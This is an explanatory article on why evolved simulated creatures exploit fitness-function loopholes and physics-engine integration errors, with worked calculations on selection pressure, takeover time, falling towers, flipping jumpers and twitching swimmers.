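# Why Evolved Simulated Creatures Cheat: Fitness Functions, Selection Pressure and Simulator Bugs

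## How simulated evolution scores, selects and breeds creatures

Evolved virtual creatures are simulated animals or robots whose bodies and controllers come from a computer version of natural selection. A program generates a population of random creatures, measures how well each performs a task in a simulated physical world, and breeds the next population from the best performers. In one experiment that rewarded speed over land, the creatures became tall, rigid towers that gained speed by falling over. In another that rewarded swimming, creatures reached unrealistic speeds by twitching small body parts, which gave them energy from errors in the simulator's arithmetic.

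Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, ran both experiments and published his block creatures in 1994. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994), a short video of the results, points viewers to outtakes that show "unexpected methods of cheating". The program copies whatever scored well, and sometimes a behaviour scores well in a way that the designer did not intend and would reject. Such a behaviour is called a degenerate strategy, and the creature using it has no concept of the rules it seems to break. How easily a degenerate strategy appears and how fast it spreads depend on the details of the evolutionary loop. Sims's settings are a useful example because later researchers built on them.

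### From genotype to score

A creature starts as a genotype, the coded description that the program copies and mutates. Sims's genotypes were graphs, made of nodes joined by arrows. Each node described a rigid block's dimensions, the type of joint that attached the block to its parent, and how far that joint could bend. Each arrow set where the next block attached. An arrow could lead back to the node it started from, so one description of a segment could produce a chain of segments. Two arrows to the same node produced a pair of matching limbs.

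The program uses this description to build the phenotype, which is the body and the controller that moves it. Each of Sims's nodes carried a small circuit. Sensors measured joint angles, contacts and the direction of a light, neurons combined those signals using functions such as sums, thresholds and sine waves, and effectors turned the results into forces at the joints. Sims capped each force in proportion to the cross-section of the blocks at the joint, so a creature with thin limbs was also weak.

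The program first gave a score of zero to any creature that had too many parts or whose parts still overlapped after a brief simulation meant to push them apart. It tested the others in the simulated world for about ten simulated seconds each. To save computing time, it ended a trial early if the creature did not move at all or was doing somewhat worse than the weakest survivors of the previous generation.

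A fitness function then turns the simulated behaviour into a score, which determines how much the creature reproduces. Sims wrote a different function for each task. For creatures meant to follow a light, he ran several trials with the light in different places and averaged the creature's speed towards it. The way a creature moves affects its reproduction only through this score.

Experimenters see very little of the behaviour behind the scores. Sims thought that watching and scoring every trial would take too much patience, so he inspected the most successful creatures after each run. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020), a collection of first-hand anecdotes from researchers in the field, argues that experimenters regularly overestimate how well a simple measure captures the success they have in mind. It adds that exploiting the gap between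 the measure and the goal is often easier than doing the intended task.

### Breeding the next generation

Sims typically used a population of 300 and a survival ratio of one fifth. The 60 highest scorers stayed in the population unchanged, and their offspring filled the other 240 places. Each survivor produced offspring in proportion to its score.

About 40% of the offspring had a single parent and differed from it only by mutation. Another 30% came from crossover, which splices together two parents' node lists, and 30% from grafting, which connects part of one parent's graph to the other's. Mutation mostly made small changes to numbers, such as a block's length or the weight on a neuron's input, but it could also add nodes and redirect arrows. A run lasted 50 to 100 generations, and 100 generations took around three hours on a 32-processor Connection Machine CM-5, a supercomputer of the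 time.

Because most mutations are small, a population can settle on a local optimum, a design that small mutations cannot improve even though better designs exist. For example, a slightly taller tower falls slightly faster, but a tower with the beginnings of a leg probably just falls badly. Sims noticed that the creatures within a run often became nearly alike, while separate runs produced completely different ways of moving, so he ran many separate evolutions for each task.

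### Selection pressure and takeover time

Selection pressure is how strongly reproduction favours higher scores over lower ones. *Adaptation and Self-Organization in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2009) gives essentially this definition and notes that most common selection schemes have a parameter that adjusts the pressure. Three selection schemes matter for the cases in later sections.

Truncation selection keeps the top fraction of the population and discards the rest. Cantú-Paz's *Selection Intensity in Genetic Algorithms with Generation Gaps* describes the textbook version, in which every survivor gets the same number of copies, so a program that keeps the best fifth makes five copies of each. Fitness-proportional selection gives each creature a chance of reproducing equal to its score divided by the sum of all scores. Tournament selection draws a few creatures at random, takes the best as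 a parent, and repeats until there are enough parents. Sims used truncation to decide which creatures survived and proportional selection to decide how many offspring each survivor had.

Selection intensity measures this pressure as the rise in the average score after one round of selection, in units of the population's standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, Cantú-Paz's formulas give an intensity of about 1.4 for keeping the best fifth and 0.56 for tournaments between two creatures. Sims kept the best fifth, so his selection was strong even before he gave extra offspring to the best of the survivors.

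For the spread of a degenerate strategy, takeover time is the more useful measure. It is the number of generations in which descendants of the best individual fill the population if nothing but selection acts. Goldberg and Deb (1991), in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, derived it for several schemes. Their argument for tournaments is short. A creature other than the best can win a tournament of size s only if all s entrants come from the rest of the population. If the rest make up a share Q of the population now, they will make up Q^s in the next generation, Q^(s²) in the one after, and so on. Solving for the moment when only one place out of n remains to fill gives

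t* ≈ (ln n + ln ln n) / ln s

In Goldberg and Deb's exact solution for proportional selection, the ratio of the number of best creatures to the number of others is multiplied each generation by the ratio of their scores. Truncation has a simpler formula for the takeover time, t* = ln λ / ln(λ/μ), where λ is the population and μ the number of survivors. The lecture slides *Evolutionary Computing* credit this formula to Goldberg and Deb, although truncation isn't among the four schemes they compared. The formula can be derived by counting copies of the best creature. For a population of 300, these formulas give the following times.

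| Selection scheme | Takeover time (generations) |
| --- | --- |
| Truncation, best fifth kept | 3.5 |
| Tournaments of five | 4.6 |
| Tournaments of two | 10.7 |
| Proportional, best scores 10 times the rest | 5.0 |
| Proportional, best scores 1.1 times the rest | 120 |
| Proportional, scores spread evenly from zero to the best | 1,710 |

Truncation and tournament selection use only the order of the scores, so a degenerate strategy that beats real walking by 1% spreads as fast as one that beats it a hundredfold. Proportional selection is slow when scores are close and very fast when one creature is far ahead. *Evolutionary Computing* lists this rapid takeover by a single very fit individual as a known problem with the scheme. Degenerate strategies often score far higher than the rest, particularly when they use energy that the creature never had to produce.

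In Sims's setup, 60 of the 300 creatures survive each generation. If one creature finds a strategy that outscores all others, and all survivors reproduce equally, that creature survives and has four offspring, so the next generation has five carriers. The following two generations have 25 and 125. Those 125 carriers take all 60 survival places, so all 300 creatures in the fourth generation descend from the one that found the strategy.

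Sims gave more offspring to higher scorers, which makes a high-scoring strategy spread faster. If a new strategy scores ten times as much as each of the other 59 survivors, it gets 10/69 of the offspring, or about 35 of the 240 new places. Including the original, 36 creatures now carry it. In the next generation their offspring take about 225 of the 240 new places, and one generation later every creature carries the strategy.

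Both calculations leave out losses through mutation and mating, which can break a behaviour that depends on a precise body shape. Even if half of the offspring lose the trick in the equal-reproduction case, the carriers triple each generation instead of growing fivefold, and they still hold all 60 survival places by the fourth generation (1, 3, 9, 27, 81). Sims's survivors also stayed in the population unchanged, so bad luck in breeding couldn't remove the original creature.

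Schemes that replace the whole population offer less protection. Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini (2025), in *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms*, study the gap between the expected number of copies of an individual and the actual number. With tournaments of two in a population of 300, the best creature gets two copies on average, but if entrants return to the pool after each draw, it has about a 13% chance of never entering a tournament. A degenerate strategy carried by a single creature can be lost this way, but once it has a few dozen copies, such a loss is very unlikely.

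### The odds of hitting a rare fault

A strategy can spread through the population only after some creature has stumbled on it. Suppose each trial has a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering a simulator fault in a way that raises the score. A run of 300 creatures for 100 generations contains 30,000 trials. The chance that none of them triggers the fault this way is (1 − 1/10,000)^30,000, or about 0.05, so there is about a 95% chance that at least one does. A programmer who checked the simulator by watching 20 random trials would have a 0.2% chance of seeing it.

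The calculation treats every trial as an independent draw, which isn't quite right, partly because a deterministic simulator repeats the same trial for an unchanged survivor. The documentation for MuJoCo, a physics engine widely used in robotics research, states in *Computation* that identical saved states lead to identical next states within one software version and on one type of machine. If Sims's 60 survivors added nothing new each generation, a 100-generation run would contain about 24,000 distinct trials, and the probability would fall to 91%.

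Offspring behave much like their parents, which could raise or lower the number. Many trials therefore test nearly the same motion, and a population that has settled far from the fault may never reach it. But a creature that triggers the fault only weakly may gain a little score from it and leave more offspring close to the fault. Contacts also add some variety. According to MuJoCo's documentation, any numerical difference between two states, however small, becomes significant over time when bodies touch. Without knowing the fault, my guess would be wrong in any particular case, but 95% is a reasonable order-of-magnitude figure.

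Sims expected evolving creatures to find any bug that leaked energy, and even to exploit rounding errors. He is more likely to be right about common faults than rare ones. A one-in-a-million fault would turn up in only about 3% of runs, so it would take roughly a hundred runs to find it with 95% probability.

### One time step of a physics engine

These bugs are in the physics engine, the program that computes forces, motion and contacts for simulated bodies. The engine calculates the state of the world at short intervals, called time steps, rather than continuously. Sims's simulator typically took one to five steps per thirtieth of a second, so a ten-second trial had about 300 to 1,500 steps.

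The engine does four things in each step. The order below is one of several in use, and *Contact Models in Robotics* (2023) stresses that the procedure varies greatly between engines.

**Forces.** The engine adds up gravity, the creature's muscle forces and any drag, then works out how each part accelerates. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives the jointed-body version of Newton's "mass times acceleration equals force" as M(q)q̈ = τ − h(q, q̇) − ∇V(q). Here q is the positions of the joints, q̇ their velocities and q̈ their accelerations. M is the body's inertia, τ the applied forces, h the effects that depend on velocity, and V the potential energy, such as that of gravity.

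The integrator is the numerical method that advances positions and velocities by one time step. The simplest method multiplies the acceleration by the length of the step to get the change in velocity, and the velocity by the length of the step to get the change in position. This treats the acceleration as constant during the step, when in reality it changes, so every step leaves a small error. Shorter steps reduce the error but take more computing time.

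In collision detection, the engine looks for solid bodies that touch or overlap. It usually starts with a quick test on rough outlines, then does the exact geometry only for pairs that might be in contact. Because bodies move in jumps, a foot can be above the ground at one step and below it at the next, and this overlap is called penetration. A foot moving down at 5 metres per second covers about 17 centimetres in a thirtieth of a second, or more than 3 centimetres per step if the engine takes five steps in that time. Sims's program shortened the time step when it found a new penetration deeper than a set tolerance.

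When simulated bodies overlap, the physics engine pushes them apart. Sims used instantaneous kicks for fast impacts and spring forces for slow ones. The engine in *ComFree-Sim* (Borse, Xie and colleagues, 2026) predicts how the bodies would move without contact, measures how far they would then overlap, and applies a push that grows with the depth of the overlap and the speed of approach. MuJoCo deliberately allows some penetration, on the grounds that all real materials deform a little.

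Borse and colleagues call this last job contact resolution and identify it as the stage that most affects physical fidelity, numerical stability and running time. It is also a likely place for errors to add energy to the simulation. The engine calculates the push on a simulated foot from its overlap with the ground, and part of that overlap may exist only because the time step was long. The push can then return more energy than the foot brought to the ground, which cannot happen to a real foot.

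Physics engines contain checks for errors. MuJoCo, for example, tests positions, velocities and accelerations at every step for invalid or unacceptably large values, and resets the simulation if it finds any. This catches a simulation that becomes unstable, but it would miss a creature that gains a little energy at each step and stays within the limits.

### Fitness loopholes and simulator exploits

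The falling tower is an example of a fitness loophole. A real tower would also pick up speed as it fell, so the tower didn't need an error in the simulated physics. It scored well because the scoring rule equated speed with walking. The twitching swimmer is a simulator exploit because it depended on an error in the simulator. A practical way to tell the two apart is to imagine the same creature in a simulator with perfect physics. If it would still score well, the designer has to change the scoring rule or the trial conditions. Otherwise, the designer has to repair the physics engine.

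Lehman and colleagues make nearly the same distinction. They chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions and sorted them into four groups, two of which they call "misspecified fitness functions" and "unintended debugging". The distinction also applies outside creature evolution. One of their examples of a misspecified fitness function is an evolved lens system that scored twice as well as the best designs from an earlier optimisation study. It met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

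Some cases are hard to classify, mostly when the physical model and the scoring rule are the same piece of code. The computer scientist William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and their model of the forces between atoms determined the score. The winning arrangement put all the atoms at the same point in space. Lehman and colleagues classify this as a misspecified fitness function, but accurate physics would not have given the arrangement that score, so by the test above it is a simulator exploit. The physicists blamed the evolutionary algorithm for violating the laws of physics, and Punch's team asked why the physics model had not ruled this out. The physicists patched the model, but the next run produced low-energy results that broke a different physical law. They then ended the collaboration.

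## Creatures that fell over instead of walking or jumping

Sims found a fitness loophole in a score for movement on land, and Peter Krčah, a computer scientist at Charles University in Prague, later had the same problem twice when he bred creatures to jump. The two researchers tried several scoring rules, and simple mechanics is enough to work out what score a body would get under each rule without walking or jumping.

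### What a falling tower earns

Sims scored each land creature on its average speed over the ground during a ten-second trial. According to Lehman and colleagues, he had hoped the creatures would evolve limbs or snakelike motions, but he got towers that fell over. Some then somersaulted, which kept them moving forward for longer.

A thin, uniform tower 10 metres tall has its centre of mass 5 metres up. If the tower pivots about its foot until it lies flat, its centre of mass moves 5 metres sideways. Over ten seconds, that is an average of 0.5 metres per second, with no muscles, joints or neurons. If the tower kept tumbling until it stood upside down, its centre of mass would move 10 metres sideways in total, and it would score 1 metre per second over the same time.

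The score is 0.05 metres per second for each metre of height, so a 28-metre tower matches a person walking at 1.4 metres per second. Taller towers take longer to fall, but the time grows only with the square root of the height. In Earth gravity, a 10-metre tower that starts with a lean of 5 degrees is flat after about 3 seconds. A 40-metre tower with the same lean needs about 6 seconds and scores 2 metres per second. Above roughly 110 metres, extra height no longer raises the score because the tower is still falling when the trial ends.

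The energy for this movement comes from the creature's starting position. A 10-metre tower that the program builds standing up releases about 49 joules per kilogram as it falls. Sims had limited how hard a creature's muscles could push, but a tall body started with more energy without any muscle work.

### Letting the body settle first

Sims closed the loophole by letting each creature settle before he scored it. He ran the simulation without friction or muscle forces until the height of the creature's centre of mass reached a stable minimum, and then began the trial.

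A creature without muscles can't hold itself up or push off. Without friction, flat ground can push a body only straight upwards, so nothing moves its centre of mass sideways. As the 10-metre tower falls, its foot slides one way, its top goes the other, and its centre of mass comes straight down. The tower therefore starts its trial lying flat, with no sideways speed and no height left to fall from. Turning off friction also brings down shapes that friction would otherwise hold up, such as two legs leaning against each other.

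The repair works for any body that would fall or unfold by itself. It is less effective against a body that stands firmly and then tips itself over, because a block on a flat base is already stable. If the 10-metre tower is 1 metre wide, it has to raise its centre of mass by only 2.5 centimetres to tip over its bottom edge, after which its centre of mass drops about 4.5 metres. A creature that could use its muscles to rock itself that far would collect nearly all of the original reward.

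Another of Sims's experiments, shown in his video, suggests that this worry is reasonable. Two creatures started on opposite sides of a cube and competed for control of it. After eight seconds, each scored higher the closer it was to the cube and the further away its opponent was. A tall creature could do well by toppling onto the cube, so Sims again let the bodies settle under gravity. He also made taller creatures start further back by fitting each one beneath a plane that sloped upward away from the cube. With a 45-degree slope, a 10-metre tower would have to start 10 metres behind the plane's lower edge, which would cancel the distance it could gain by falling. Even with both measures, some creatures reached the cube by stretching out as they fell forward onto it, though they did have to use their muscles.

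Lengthening the trial is a weak fix, though it looks simpler. Over a minute, the 10-metre tower would average only 0.08 metres per second, while a steady walker would keep its full score. But each trial would take six times as much computing, and a taller tower would regain the lost speed.

### Two ways to score a jump

Krčah's jumpers were based on Sims's creatures. *Evolving virtual creatures revisited* (2007) describes a complete rebuild of Sims's creatures, with all their body and control properties, on the Open Dynamics Engine, a free physics library. Krčah (2008), in *Towards Efficient Evolutionary Design of Autonomous Robots*, then proposed a new algorithm for evolving bodies and controllers together. Lehman and colleagues, who include Sims and Krčah, describe what happened when Krčah selected for jumping.

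Krčah first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached during the test. This usually produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres off the ground, but occasionally it produced a tall tower that scored well by standing still.

The tower could match a jumper without being very tall. A 15-centimetre jumper with its centre of gravity halfway up scores 7.5 centimetres for its standing height and 7 for the jump, or 14.5 in all. A uniform tower of 29 centimetres gets the same score without moving. About half of the jumper's score also came from its build, so the rule rewarded height in every creature, including those that jumped.

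Under Krčah's replacement rule, a creature's score was the greatest height above the ground reached during the test by the block that had been lowest at the start. A motionless tower now scored nothing. Some of the creatures evolved under this rule were extremely tall, and their scores were nearly ten times better.

There was reason to doubt this apparent breakthrough in jumping. The height of a jump depends on the energy the muscles supply per kilogram of body, so jumping ten times as high takes ten times as much energy per kilogram. Under Sims's cap on muscle force, the work the muscles can do grows no faster than the body's weight, so making a creature bigger should not make it jump higher.

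Krčah found the explanation by watching the creatures. Each had a few large blocks, something like a head, on top of a long thin pole. It kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, turning over and swinging the foot into the air. Because the foot had been the lowest block at the start, the program measured its height above the ground and recorded a very high jump. If the tenfold gain is relative to the 7-centimetre jumpers, the foot rose to nearly 70 centimetres, which a pole of about that length would allow.

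The replacement rule failed because it kept measuring the block that was lowest at the start of the test, even after the body turned over and the head became the lowest part. A creature has jumped when every part of it is off the ground, and a block's height shows this only while that block is the lowest.

Sims scored his own jumpers by the maximum height of the lowest part of the creature. If this means whichever part is lowest at each moment, the difference from Krčah's rule is small to write down and large in effect. With z_i(t) as the height of block i at time t, and k as the block that is lowest at the start, the two scores are

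Krčah's replacement rule: max over t of z_k(t)

Sims's rule: max over t of [min over i of z_i(t)]

Under Sims's rule the pole scores nothing once its head is on the ground, but it could still score in mid-fall. If the kick swings the light foot up level with the head within 0.2 seconds, the head of a 70-centimetre creature has fallen only about 20 centimetres. For an instant the whole creature is about 50 centimetres off the ground, even though its centre of mass has only fallen. A stricter rule would count only how far the centre of mass rises after the last block leaves the ground. The table compares the four rules for three creatures, using rough figures for illustration.

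| What the rule measures | 15 cm creature that jumps 7 cm | 70 cm tower that stands still | 70 cm top-heavy pole that flips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest point of the centre of gravity (Krčah) | 14.5 cm | 35 cm | about 60 cm |
| Highest point of the block that started lowest (Krčah) | 7 cm | 0 | about 70 cm |
| Highest point of whichever block is lowest at the time (Sims) | 7 cm | 0 | up to about 50 cm |
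| Rise of the centre of mass after take-off | 7 cm | 0 | about 0 |

Under the take-off rule, a tall body could also drop, bounce and get credit for the bounce, so Sims's settling phase would have to run first. The settling phase would not have fixed Krčah's centre-of-gravity rule, because a tower with a flat base is still standing when the phase ends.

### Why falling turns up before walking

Lehman and colleagues explain both cases by saying that falling is easier to evolve than active movement. In the genotype, a block's length is a single number, which Sims's mutations changed in proportion to its current size. If each successful mutation adds 20%, thirteen of them turn a 1-metre tower into one more than 10 metres tall, and each step raises the score immediately. Random bodies in the first generation that were tall and unsteady already scored something.

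A walking creature needs a joint that bends in a useful direction, a limb that meets the ground in a useful place, a neuron that produces a rhythm, and a connection of suitable strength from that neuron to the joint. A creature with only three of these may score close to zero, which leaves selection with little to favour. The parts also have to fit each other. A longer leg may need a slower swing, so a mutation that would improve the body can ruin the gait until the controller evolves to match.

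Cheney, Bongard and colleagues (2016) observe in *On the Difficulty of Co-Optimizing Morphology and Control in Evolved Virtual Creatures* that evolved creatures had barely grown more complex in over two decades, although many researchers had proposed better algorithms. They suggest that the cause is a more basic difficulty in evolving body and controller together. The tower avoids this difficulty because it has no controller for a change in its body to disrupt.

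The outcome then depends on which strategy evolves first. Suppose a population is full of towers that score 0.5 metres per second by falling over, and a mutation produces a clumsy walker that scores 0.1. Selection eliminates the walker immediately, although its descendants might have become faster than the towers.

Protecting new designs for a time gives a clumsy walker a better chance of surviving. Krčah's algorithm does this by grouping similar creatures into species, so that a new design competes mostly with its own kind. But this protects new pole-shaped creatures that fall over as much as new walkers. The algorithm also starts from minimal structures and lets them grow, so early on it tries bodies with few parts, such as a heavy head on a pole.

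### One moment or one point

All of these scores used a small measurement in place of a behaviour. For a creature that moves in a straight line, average speed depends only on where its centre of mass is at the beginning and end of the trial. Krčah's centre-of-gravity rule used the greatest height of one point, and his lowest-block rule used the greatest height of one block. But walking is a cycle that a creature can repeat for as long as the trial lasts, and a jump involves the whole body. These measurements are useful for judging how good a known walker or jumper is, but much worse for judging whether a creature is walking or jumping at all.

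What the designer would accept also matters. In *Evolution of Virtual Catapults*, Chaumont, Egli and Adami rebuilt Sims's system and bred creatures to throw a block, scoring the distance between the block and the thrower's centre of gravity. One thrower, called the "acrobat", started out standing on its projectile, jerked itself into a somersault and let go when the projectile reached its highest point. Other throwers dropped part of their own weight on one side to fling the block from an arm on the other, so they got their energy from falling weight, as the falling tower did.

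Chaumont and colleagues counted these as good solutions, and compared the acrobat to footballers who somersault into a throw-in. They wanted to see how many ways of throwing would evolve, so a creature that used its own fall to throw had still done the task. Their score could also have rewarded a creature for dropping the block and walking away from it, but they could stop a trial as soon as the block came to rest. They describe this as a way to save computer time, and it also leaves a creature that drops its block almost no time to walk away.

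## Swimmers that drew energy from integration error

The falling towers and flipping poles obeyed the simulated laws of motion, so Sims and Krčah had to change what they measured or how a trial began. Some of Sims's early swimmers instead exploited a fault in the integrator. According to Lehman and colleagues, they reached unrealistic speeds by quickly twitching small parts of their bodies. The score rewarded fast swimming, and these creatures did swim fast inside the simulation.

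Sims's first simulator used the Euler method, the simplest integrator. It worked well for typical motion, but in fast motion its errors built up, and twitching creatures gained energy that their muscles had not supplied. The system he published in 1994 used a Runge-Kutta-Fehlberg method, which estimates its own error and adapts the time step. He warned that energy-leaking bugs "will inevitably be discovered and exploited by the evolving creatures". He thought letting creatures find the bugs was a lazy and often amusing way to debug a simulator, but not necessarily the most practical.

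### Why the Euler method adds energy

A block on a frictionless spring shows the fault in its simplest form. A real block of this kind would swing back and forth for ever with the same energy. Let x be its distance from the resting point, v its velocity and ω its angular frequency, which is 2π times the number of swings per second. The spring accelerates the block by −ω²x. The Euler method (also called explicit or forward Euler) takes a step of length h using only the values from the start of the step:

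x_new = x + hv

v_new = v − hω²x

The block's energy per kilogram is E = ½(v² + ω²x²). Putting the new values into this formula gives

E_new = ½[(v − hω²x)² + ω²(x + hv)²] = (1 + h²ω²)E

The cross terms, −2hω²xv and +2hω²xv, cancel, so the energy grows by the same factor at every step, wherever the block is in its swing.

The block gains energy because the method uses the spring's pull from the start of each step for the whole step. While the block moves outward, the pull should strengthen during the step, so the method brakes the block too little. On the way back the pull should weaken, so the method speeds the block up too much.

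Sims did not report the time step of his first simulator, so the numbers here are illustrative. With a step of 0.01 seconds, a block that swings once per second (1 Hz) gains about 0.4% of its energy per step, so its energy grows about 1.5-fold per second. At 5 Hz the gain is about 10% per step, and the energy grows about 12,000-fold per second. The growth rate is roughly hω² per second, where h is the time step and ω is the angular frequency, so swinging five times as fast makes the rate about 25 times as high.

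Even the slow swing would end a ten-second trial with about 50 times its starting energy. A programmer who tested this simulator on a frictionless pendulum would have noticed the gain, but Sims's swimmers moved in simulated water, where drag can hide an error of this size.

### How drag hides the error at low speed

Sims's water was simple. He switched off gravity and gave every exposed moving surface a force that resisted its motion, in proportion to its area and to how fast it pushed against the water. For the block on the spring, this adds a term −cv to the acceleration, where c measures the strength of the drag per kilogram. Over a full swing, each Euler step then multiplies the energy by an average of

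1 − hc + h²ω²

The drag removes energy at a rate of about c per second at any frequency, while the integrator adds it at a rate of hω², so the swing grows only if hω² is larger than c.

Suppose c is 2 per second and the step is still 0.01 seconds. A 1 Hz swing should have 14% of its energy left after one second, but the Euler method leaves it with 20%. Both swings die away quickly, so someone watching would not notice the error. At about 2.3 Hz, the integration error adds as much energy as drag removes. At 5 Hz, the energy grows about 2,000-fold per second despite the drag.

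Small parts pass the break-even point more easily than large ones. Halving every side of the block cuts its mass to an eighth and its surface area to a quarter. On the same spring, the integrator then adds energy eight times as fast, while drag removes it only twice as fast.

Two features of Sims's published system behaved like springs, although the creatures' genotypes did not specify springs as such. When a joint bent past its limit, a spring force pushed it back, so a part that rattled against its limits was bouncing on a spring. A muscle could also take its signal directly from the sensor for its own joint's angle, and with a negative weight on that connection, it pulled the part back harder the further the joint bent. The cap on a muscle's force depended on the larger of the two blocks at its joint, so a small block attached to a large one could have a powerful muscle. I can't tell which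 of these features the early twitchers used, if either.

Evolution can take either route in small steps, because mutations can slightly change a part's size or the weight on its sensor. Once a part twitches fast enough to gain more energy from integration error than it loses to drag, each mutation that shrinks it or strengthens its reflex adds a little more energy.

### From a twitch to a fast swim

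Extra energy in a limb isn't enough to make a creature travel. In empty space, a shaking limb makes the rest of the body shake too, but the centre of mass stays in place. In water, the limb pushes against the water, and the creature moves if its strokes push harder one way than the other.

In Sims's water, where drag is proportional to speed, moving a paddle back quickly and forward slowly gives no advantage if its angle stays the same. The slow stroke has less drag but lasts longer, and the two pushes cancel. The paddle has to change the area it presents, as a rower's oar does. Suppose it moves backward broadside with area A₁ and forward edge-on with area A₂, both at speed w relative to a heavy body whose own drag area is A₀. The body settles at the speed where the pushes balance:

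U = w(A₁ − A₂) / (A₁ + A₂ + 2A₀)

If A₁ and A₀ are 4 and A₂ is 1, the creature travels at 23% of the paddle's speed. To swim ten times as fast, it must move the paddle ten times as fast. The power lost to the water grows with the square of the speed, so this requires 100 times the power. Sims capped the force of the muscles, which should have prevented such speeds, but an integrator that adds energy at every step can supply the missing power.

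The cap on muscle force may also explain why the creatures twitched steadily instead of flying apart. A muscle at its maximum force can't pull harder as the swing widens, so it acts like a weakening spring. The energy gained from integration error shrinks relative to the energy lost to drag, and the swing stops growing when the two are equal.

The weighting in Sims's published swimming score would have favoured this exploit, because speed counted for more in the final phase of the trial, when an accumulating energy error is largest. He chose this weighting so that a single push at the start would not score highly. Fixing the integrator was the sensible repair, because a penalty for fast movement would also have lowered the scores of creatures that paddled fast with their own muscles.

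### What other integrators do with energy

Semi-implicit Euler differs from the Euler method only in updating the velocity first and then using the new velocity to update the position, so x_new = x + hv_new. On the spring, this exactly preserves the quantity v² + ω²x² − hω²xv. The true energy oscillates around a fixed level without drifting, as long as hω stays below 2. MuJoCo's developers call semi-implicit Euler "strictly better" than the explicit version, which they describe in the documentation but don't offer to users.

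Implicit Euler uses the new velocity and the new acceleration, so it has to solve an equation at every step. It makes the opposite error, dividing the spring's energy by 1 + h²ω² at each step. The classical fourth-order Runge-Kutta method (RK4) calculates the forces four times per step and combines the results. The table shows what happens to the frictionless spring after one second if it starts at rest and the step is 0.01 seconds.

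| Integrator | Energy at 1 Hz | Energy at 5 Hz | Force calculations per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit Euler | 1.5 times the start | 12,000 times the start | 1 |
| Semi-implicit Euler | within about 3% of the start | within about 19% of the start | 1 |
| Implicit Euler | two thirds of the start | almost none left | 1, plus solving an equation |
| RK4 | almost unchanged | 0.13% lost | 4 |

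For an evolving population, the direction of the error matters as well as its size. Implicit Euler is very inaccurate at 5 Hz, but a twitching creature would only lose energy from the error. This could still distort the results, because creatures that paddle fast without exploiting the error would lose energy too. RK4 also loses energy on the spring until hω exceeds about 2.8, above which it adds energy.

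RK4 takes four times as much computation per step, so a fair comparison uses a step four times as long. With a 0.04-second step, RK4 loses about two thirds of the 5 Hz swing's energy in a second, which is worse than semi-implicit Euler with a 0.01-second step. At 1 Hz, RK4 is still far more accurate.

Shortening the step of explicit Euler is a poor alternative to RK4. Reducing its error at 5 Hz to RK4's 0.13% per second would take around 750,000 steps per simulated second, whereas RK4 needs 100 steps and 400 force calculations. A smaller reduction in step length leaves the problem in place at higher frequencies. In the drag example, a step ten times shorter raises the break-even frequency from about 2.3 to 7.1 Hz, and selection then favours creatures that twitch faster than 7.1 Hz.

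An adaptive method avoids choosing one step size for every creature. Kurtz and Castro (2025), in *CENIC*, describe the usual procedure. The integrator calculates the next state in two ways, one more accurate than the other, and treats the difference e as an estimate of the error. If e is within a chosen tolerance ε, it accepts the step. Otherwise it tries again. Either way, the next step it tries has length

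h_new = h(ε/e)^(1/p)

where p depends on the method. The standard Runge-Kutta-Fehlberg method has p = 5, so an error 32 times too large cuts the step in half. It needs six force calculations per step. When a creature twitches quickly, the steps get shorter until the error fits the tolerance.

Some of Sims's creatures took longer to simulate than others because their movement forced the simulator to take very short time steps. His program began each new generation before the slowest trials had finished, and it left those creatures out of that round of breeding. Creatures that needed very short steps therefore risked missing their chance to reproduce, but so did creatures that were slow to simulate only because they had complicated bodies.

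An adaptive integrator limits the error in each step but does not remove it. If the remaining error adds energy, selection can still favour creatures that exploit it, though the gain should be small if the tolerance is tight.

### Why most robotics simulators keep fixed steps

Sims's choice of error-controlled integration remains unusual in robotics. Kurtz and Castro list Bullet, MuJoCo, Isaac Sim, RaiSim, Genesis and Drake among the simulators that advance in discrete time steps. Error-controlled methods are standard in engineering software for cars and aircraft, but stiff contacts force them to take extremely short steps, and roboticists usually need speed more than accuracy.

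Kurtz and Castro's own method, CENIC, narrows this gap. In one test, a simulated robot dropped thin objects into a bin and then emptied the bin onto a wire dish rack. With fixed steps, they had to shorten each step to 1 millisecond to remove the visible errors, and the simulation ran at 21% of real time. With adaptive steps, CENIC removed the errors at 342% of real time, about 16 times as fast, because it took short steps only when the motion required them.

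Kurtz and Castro also tested energy conservation with a simulated bouncing ball that should have lost no energy. Of their two versions, the one that conserved energy better was 5 to 20 times slower in a harder test with many contacts. They chose the faster one, partly because strict energy conservation is rarely critical in robotics. That assumption is reasonable for a robot arm following a recorded movement, but riskier when thousands of controllers compete for a score, because any controller that gains energy from the error may have an advantage.

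### Rounding errors and drifting joints

Integration error comes from treating continuous motion as a series of jumps, so it would exist even on a computer with perfect arithmetic. Rounding error exists because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits. In the 5 Hz example, explicit Euler was wrong by about one part in ten at every step, whereas a single-precision number, which holds about seven significant digits, is wrong by less than one part in ten million. The twitching swimmers' energy gain therefore did not depend on rounding error.

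Shorter steps reduce integration error but can make rounding worse. Suppose a program calculates a velocity by subtracting two positions near 1 metre and dividing by the time step. In single precision, neighbouring numbers at that size are about 0.00000012 metres apart. A rounding difference of that size becomes a velocity error of about 0.12 millimetres per second with a step of 1 millisecond, and 1.2 millimetres per second with a step of 0.1 milliseconds.

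*Physically Accurate Rigid-Body Dynamics in Particle-Based Simulation* (2026) reports that position-based dynamics, a method that moves particles first and then works out their velocities, loses precision in its velocity update and doesn't conserve momentum. As a result, "ghost forces" accumulate and objects drift off course. The drift grew with the number of particles. A corrected version of the method calculated positions about as accurately as MuJoCo.

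Slow drift in the joints is a third kind of error. Some engines store each body's position separately and treat a joint as a rule that two bodies must stay attached. Small errors let the bodies separate, and the engine has to pull them back together. Several engines have a setting for this, the error reduction parameter, which applies a corrective force. Legged Robotics, which publishes a benchmark of physics engines, sets it to zero in most tests because the system no longer conserves energy or momentum when this artificial force is applied. Rapier, another engine, runs extra calculations without the corrective forces so that the energy they add doesn't remain in the simulation, according to its *integration parameters* documentation page.

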